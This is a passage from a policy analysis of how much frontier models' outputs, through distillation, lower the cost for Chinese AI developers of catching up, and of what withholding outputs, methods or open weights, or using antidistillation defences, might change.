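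In May 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in response to Epoch AI's finding of a four-month lag that good quantitative analysis of distillation's contribution was lacking. That gap largely remains. In July, Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. They call distillation's influence "plausibly significant" but don't quantify it.

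### Why the shares don't simply add up

Using logarithms to divide the cost decline gives each factor the same share, whatever order they are counted in, only if each factor's effect doesn't depend on the others. Cheaper chips nearly meet this condition because they lower the price of every operation. Frontier teachers don't, because a developer can often use something else instead.

Developers can use extra compute in place of a teacher. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that a model doesn't need a teacher's examples before reinforcement learning, because it can train repeatedly on its own correct solutions, as in *STaR*. This works, Beren writes, but is "a bit inefficient in compute". Developers can also use other data, such as the records of real use that Interconnected describes. A teacher's answers can also spare a follower some of the experiments needed to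 find a good training method, but the cost of the final run doesn't reflect that saving.

In the following invented example, a teacher and better data partly replace each other.

| What the developer has | Cost of reaching the level |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | $100 million |
| Better data only | $20 million |
| A teacher only | $25 million |
| Both | $10 million |

Better data alone makes the model five times cheaper, and a teacher alone makes it four times cheaper. Together they make it ten times cheaper rather than 20, because their benefits partly overlap. If a developer with both loses the teacher first, its cost doubles, so the teacher accounts for ln 2 / ln 10, or 30%, of the tenfold fall. If it loses the better data first, then losing the teacher quadruples the cost, and the teacher accounts for 60%.

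Economists often deal with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. The average is called the factor's Shapley value, and the teacher's is 45% in this example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the same technique to explain why models improved, and attributes 5–40% of the gain to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. A simple comparison in the same paper, using the logarithms of a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and a million-fold increase in compute, attributes 42% to algorithms.

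The average is a reasonable way to divide credit for the past cost decline. The 30% figure is the right one for a developer that is about to lose its teacher but would keep everything else.

Factors can also strengthen each other, in which case the teacher's share is larger if it is removed first. CNAS thinks that a teacher's worked solutions and reinforcement learning strengthen each other in this way. Suppose a teacher alone cuts the cost twofold, reinforcement learning alone cuts it twofold, and the two together cut it tenfold. Removing the teacher first then raises the cost fivefold, for a share of 70%. Beren gives a reason to doubt this for reinforcement learning on checkable problems, arguing that getting a model to its first few successes is rarely the bottleneck, and that errors in checking the answers and the variety of the practice tasks matter more.

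### A defensible range

The experiments support the view that teachers cut costs two- to sixfold for a broad range of abilities. The upper end is the limit that Epoch AI derives from Olmo 3. The total fall in cost is just as uncertain. The table shows the teachers' share of that fall over three years for three rates of decline in the compute needed, using Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year.

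| Yearly fall in compute | Total fall in cost over three years | Share if teachers save 2-fold | Share if they save 4-fold | Share if they save 6-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 90-fold | 15% | 31% | 40% |
| 6-fold | 710-fold | 11% | 21% | 27% |
| 10-fold | 3,300-fold | 9% | 17% | 22% |

Frontier teachers therefore plausibly account for about 10–40% of the cost decline, with 20% as a middle guess. The top of the range is hard to defend. If compute needs fall threefold a year and teachers reduce them sixfold over three years, all other software improvements reduce them only about 1.65-fold a year. That is almost exactly Gundlach's rate for algorithms alone, which leaves no room for gains from better data from any other source.

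These figures are based on the assumptions that the three years began before useful teachers existed and that the saving had reached its full size by the end. If the period began after followers already had good teachers, the share would be smaller, and it would be zero if the saving had already stopped growing. The figures are also based on the assumptions that the factors are independent and that the teacher is already paid for. A developer that had to train its own teacher for a single student might save nothing.

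The share could be much larger for narrow skills. Epoch AI found savings of orders of magnitude on a mathematics test, and a 100-fold saving would be 57% of even the largest fall in the table.

The range covers all teachers, including a company's own flagship model and year-old open models. The part that requires answers from a current leading model must be smaller, but none of these methods can isolate it.

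## Whether the cost curve would flatten if leaders withheld outputs and methods

If cheap replication depends on the current leaders, it should become slower or more expensive when they withhold outputs or methods. Leading developers have done this since 2023, usually restricting one thing at a time, so each restriction is a partial test of that dependence.

### What leaders have withheld so far

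| Date | What the developer withheld | What outsiders could still get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4's size, design, training data and compute | Answers and test scores |
| September 2024 | The reasoning traces of OpenAI's o1 | Final answers and summaries of the reasoning |
| 2025 | The traces of Google's Gemini models, which Google had shown at first | Final answers and summaries |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, except for selected organisations | Anthropic's description and test results |
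| November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research | METR's conclusions |

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training data in 2020, so withholding these details for GPT-4 was a change of policy. According to Interconnects, Google probably hid Gemini's reasoning traces for fear of distillation, after researchers had used them in well-known early work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also summarises the reasoning of its Claude 4 models, and that many providers no longer return the probabilities of possible next tokens.

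Some restrictions had other motives. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Leaders have also become more open about their pretraining losses, which OpenAI and Anthropic both published within a month of METR's assessment.

None of the earlier restrictions visibly flattened the cost curve. DeepSeek surpassed GPT-4 with a sixth of its compute, and two Chinese companies released reasoning models within 11 weeks of o1's preview. Nearly two years after that preview, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a shrinking gap.

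These are weak tests, because the leaders kept selling their models' answers. Hiding one thing at a time was not enough to stop followers, but nobody knows how much faster they would have moved if the reasoning traces had stayed visible.

### How providers make their answers harder to learn from

A provider can block suspected copiers, show all users less of a model's output, or alter the output they see. Blocking affects ordinary users the least. CNAS lists several measures that support it, including identity checks for new accounts, monitoring for suspicious patterns, software that classifies prompts, and searches through old logs.

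Blocking is difficult partly because leaders don't see all the traffic to their models. Cloud companies also sell access, and Amazon promises its customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the models' developers. American companies are unsure whether antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of customers' data, allow them to warn one another. One Chinese reseller of access to American models lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses, so for its customers, enforcement makes answers more expensive but not unavailable.

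A more ambitious approach is to change the text so that it still helps a reader but teaches a student model badly. In antidistillation sampling, the best-known method, the provider adjusts its model's token probabilities to favour tokens that still make sense but would probably increase a student's errors. To find these tokens, the provider runs a small stand-in for the unknown student alongside the teacher.

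Running the stand-in for every token is slow. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, use it only once, to train a small add-on to the teacher. The add-on then corrects the teacher's logit for each possible token:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + δ × aᵢ

Here zᵢ is the original logit, aᵢ is the correction, and δ sets the strength of the defence, from 0 (teacher unchanged) to 1 (full strength). The training rewards corrections that would mislead the stand-in student, but penalises large departures from the teacher's normal output.

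Other methods edit the reasoning after the model has finished. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, look for the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace and delete some of them, starting with those in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks itself, while keeping the final answer the same. They report that these deletions consistently made small student models worse. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses a small extra model to reword and rearrange the trace, on the theory that some text people can follow is still poor training material.

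### What these defences cost ordinary users

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine simple defences by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-parameter one. The table shows the strongest version of each kind. The last column shows the teacher's accuracy for an ordinary user, calculated from Jiang's figures for proportional loss.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
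| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Rewording every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| Replacing 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

The first three defences hurt paying customers more than they hurt the student. Rewording broke some of the teacher's programs, lowering its programming score from 98.8% to about 87%. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect on the student, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that it had less effect in programming because the code itself contains the solution's logic.

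The last row probably exaggerates both effects. Jiang removed the working after the teacher had finished, which should have left its final answers intact. The fall to 12.6% suggests that the removal often damaged or lost the answers too, in which case the student was training on damaged answers. Leading developers also withhold less than this. They hide a separate trace but still show the customer a worked solution, so the customer's accuracy doesn't fall, and a follower can learn from that solution.

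More sophisticated defences also make the model worse for customers. Dao and colleagues tested theirs on school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. Strengthening the defence lowered the student's accuracy from 55.5% to 47.3%, but it also lowered the teacher's from 89.7% to 79.2%, which means about twice as many wrong answers for customers. Antidistillation sampling had a similar trade-off in the same tests, and it took 89 seconds to generate a batch of answers, compared with 26 for the undefended teacher and 32 with Dao and colleagues' defence.

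Libon and colleagues describe a better trade-off for antidistillation sampling, in which the student's accuracy falls by about 40% when the teacher's falls by 20%. But they found that the protection is considerably weaker against someone determined to copy the model.

Besides reducing accuracy, these defenses can make traces less useful to readers. According to Hartman and colleagues, some defended traces contain nonsense words, repeat themselves or change the subject abruptly, which erodes users' trust. Summaries can introduce errors and leave out important steps. Their own method keeps the text readable, but the first sentences it deletes are often those that express doubt about the reasoning or correct a mistake, which a careful user might particularly want to see.

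All these experiments used small models, so they can't show how a defence would affect a follower like Moonshot. But they suggest why no leader has tried to make its answers useless for training. Customers who got twice as many wrong answers would switch to a competitor.

### Z.AI's late model and Moonshot's new teachers

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards. Reuters reported on 26 November that this had slowed Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

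Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, the roughly three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the model was behind schedule, and one said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company had begun using Google's and Meta's models instead because their latest releases were attractive substitutes. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes the same shift at many Chinese companies, citing people with direct knowledge.

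The switch fits the idea that teachers are replaceable, since Moonshot lost easy access to two leaders and turned to two others. But the replacements were also new models from leading American companies. Moonshot could have used older open-weight models or its own Kimi K3, so it evidently expected to learn more from Google's and Meta's models. A follower this close to the frontier may therefore need a current leader's model as a teacher, though not any particular leader's.

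The switch also shows how hard it is for two companies to close off the supply. Each leader must spend staff time on its own defences and may lose customers because of them, while a rival with weaker defences can undo much of the benefit. CNAS recommends that American companies share warning signs through a common forum, which would help with detection but would not give every company the same reason to turn customers away.

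### How much delay has already happened

Most of the delay in these reports is a forecast, and much of it has a cause other than leaders withholding outputs and methods. On 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to provide such chips to a foreign data centre if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*).

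That is a low limit for training a large model. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 750 chips would take about five months to repeat V3's pretraining and more than eight months to match the training compute of Kimi K2.5. Cornelißen also cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

| Company | What had happened by 26 November | What the sources expected |
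| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 was unlikely to meet its November target, and Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year | Release in early 2027 or later, because of the computing rule |
| Moonshot | Work had slowed by an unstated amount | Twelve months or more between major models, up from six, if it loses all its overseas computing |

The computing rule had been in force for only a week, so it probably doesn't explain why Z.AI was already late, though data centres may have begun turning Chinese customers away earlier. Moonshot had not missed a release. It announced Kimi K3 in July, so at its usual pace Kimi K4 would arrive around January. The forecast that K4 might slip to mid-2027 is based on Moonshot losing access to chips, not on distillation.

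So far, the visible effect of the safeguards is a delay of about a month at one company, which a single anonymous source attributes only partly to them. The source may be right, but a company insider might also prefer to blame American restrictions for ordinary technical trouble. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as Z.AI's existing base model, and training a much larger model often takes longer than planned. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

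Three days before the report, Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which is built on the existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI was still finding ways to make capability cheaper while the safeguards were in force. GLM-5.4 could still have had a teacher, though, because Z.AI could have trained it on answers collected earlier or on answers from other companies' models.

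Ahmed warns of a gap of up to nine months, which is only two months more than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. If the gap did reach nine months, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase came from safeguards and how much from chips.

The two restrictions also multiply each other's effects. Suppose a follower needs four times as much computation without its teacher and loses half its chips in the same month. Training would then take eight times as long. People inside the company would see one long delay and could reasonably blame either restriction.

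### How long losing a teacher would set followers back

A loss of teachers can be converted into time. If followers lose a teacher saving of s, and all other improvements keep cutting the cost r-fold a year, the cost returns to its earlier level after:

delay in years = ln s / ln r

The table uses yearly falls in cost of 4.5-fold and 15-fold, which combine the improvement in chips with threefold and tenfold falls in the compute needed.

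| Teacher saving lost | Delay if costs otherwise fall 4.5-fold a year | Delay if they fall 15-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 6-fold | 14 months | 8 months |

These delays assume that followers lose the whole saving and find no substitute. If an older open model preserved half of a fourfold saving, followers would lose only a twofold saving, and the delay would be three to six months. The cost would then start from a higher level but fall as quickly as before, unless the saving had still been growing. The estimates of r may already include some help from teachers, in which case the true delays would be somewhat longer.

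The formula also assumes that a follower can buy more computation when needed. A company that can't get the chips may have to wait longer than the table suggests, or settle for a smaller model.

### Whether a leader would stop selling access

A lab that considered distillation an extreme danger could stop selling API access and offer its models only inside its own products, which is the surest way to withhold their answers. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that no leading lab will risk this soon, because API access is a fundamental part of the business. He thinks some companies may eventually do it, partly because Chinese models are undercutting them on price.

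Restricting a model to a company's own products would probably reduce copying but not end it, because people could still collect the text that a chat app or programming assistant writes. The restriction would probably also make automated collection easier to notice.

Lambert's argument applies to withdrawing access altogether, but a lab could hold back only its best model and keep selling access to other good ones. Leading labs already keep some models to themselves to generate synthetic data, as Lambert points out. A lab could also use its best model for research and sell only smaller models distilled from it. It would lose some sales, but rivals could neither query the best model nor see exactly what it could do.

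Leaders might instead withhold outputs only temporarily. If a leader used each model internally for six months before selling it, followers that needed its answers would start six months later. This delay might not show up in the usual measures of the gap, which are based on publicly known models. Followers could stay seven months behind the best public model while falling to 13 months behind the best internal one.

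Mythos Preview was a brief example of a leader withholding outputs. For two months, most outsiders knew roughly what the model could do but couldn't use it. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would take 11 months to match it, longer than their usual lag. But Mythos Preview was also a large advance, so followers would probably have needed longer than usual to match it even with full access.

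### If leaders kept their outputs from rivals only

In the mildest of three cases, leaders block rivals while ordinary customers keep their access. Methods still spread through papers, gossip and job moves, and other developers still release open-weight models. The four positions lead to different predictions, especially about models that are not yet public.

| Position | Capability already public | Capability not yet public |
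| --- | --- | --- |
| Followers depend on frontier models' answers | Costs rise most for recent levels, for which followers have collected few answers | The lag grows soon after access ends |
| Followers build most capability themselves | Costs hardly change | Progress slows slightly, and chips matter more |
| Followers depend on knowledge | Costs hardly change | The lag hardly changes while methods still spread |
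| An older or open teacher is enough | Costs hardly change at levels that open models have reached | The lag grows if new open teachers arrive later or are weaker |

The second and fourth positions are more convincing for older capabilities. Followers already have open models as capable as GPT-5, so the cost of matching it should keep falling even if every American company blocked its rivals now.

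Newer capability is harder to predict. The November reports give the first position some support, since people close to two followers said they had noticed the safeguards. But Moonshot found other teachers, so this case has not really happened yet. If Google and Meta also blocked Moonshot, a delay of several months would be plausible. A longer delay would require either that teachers save more than most experiments have found, or that a chip shortage keep followers from making up the difference.

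### If they also kept their methods secret

In the second case, leaders also stop publishing useful research and prevent most leaks.

| Position | Capability already public | Capability not yet public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followers depend on frontier models' answers | Much the same as when only answers are blocked | The lag grows, mostly because of the missing answers |
| Followers build most capability themselves | Costs keep falling through followers' own research | Progress slows somewhat, as followers repeat more failed experiments |
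| Followers depend on knowledge | Costs keep falling where the methods are known, but more slowly for recent models | The lag grows substantially |
| An older or open teacher is enough | Costs hardly change | New open teachers arrive later, because their developers must rediscover the methods |

What is already public is enough to reach levels well beyond GPT-4, even if leaders withheld their outputs and methods from now on. A follower trying to match the best models of late 2026 would have less information to work from, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what made its pretraining loss fall so quickly that year.

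A company also can't sell a model while hiding what it can do. Rivals can see from the model that a problem has been solved, which is part of what they learned from o1's preview. To withhold that proof as well, a leader would have to keep both the model and its results private.

How much further followers fell behind would depend on whether discoveries build on one another. If followers took six months longer to find each new method but could work on several at once, their lag would grow by six months and then hold steady. If each discovery depended on the one before, the delays would add up, and five discoveries would put followers two and a half years further behind. Leaders that used unreleased models to speed up their own research could pull away even faster.

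Secrecy would hurt leaders too. If all of them became secretive, each would repeat some of the others' failed experiments. They could still read the followers' research, unless the followers also stopped publishing.

### If nobody released new open-weight models either

The leaders can't bring about the third case by themselves, because many of the best open models come from Chinese followers. Those companies or their government would have to decide to do it. Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models.

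| Position | Capability already public | Capability not yet public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followers depend on frontier models' answers | Costs hardly change where open models already pass on those answers | Smaller developers lose their indirect access to leaders' answers |
| Followers build most capability themselves | Large labs carry on, but small developers must keep using old base models | Only companies that can afford pretraining keep up |
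| Followers depend on knowledge | Costs keep falling where the methods are known | The lag grows, because developers often publish their methods along with open models |
| An older or open teacher is enough | Costs keep falling up to the level of the last open model | The available teachers become steadily less useful |

This case would hurt small developers most. NetEase Youdao's $26,000 mathematics model started from a free model. A company that wanted a better base model than the last free one would have to pretrain its own, and V3's pretraining alone cost about $5.3 million by DeepSeek's accounting. For that company, the cost of reaching a new level could rise a hundredfold or more, even if Moonshot's costs barely changed.

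The fourth position predicts the sharpest change, because it relies on a steady supply of new open teachers. If no new open model appeared for two years and the frontier kept its recent pace on Epoch AI's index, its lead over the last open teacher would grow by 28 points, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Developers could still use that teacher to write simple training text and examples of familiar skills. For anything newer, they would have to rely on their own reinforcement learning or pay human experts.

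Customers might notice much less, because both leaders and followers could keep selling cheap access to models that nobody can download. The price of using a given level of capability could therefore keep falling for years after the cost of building it independently stopped falling for most developers.
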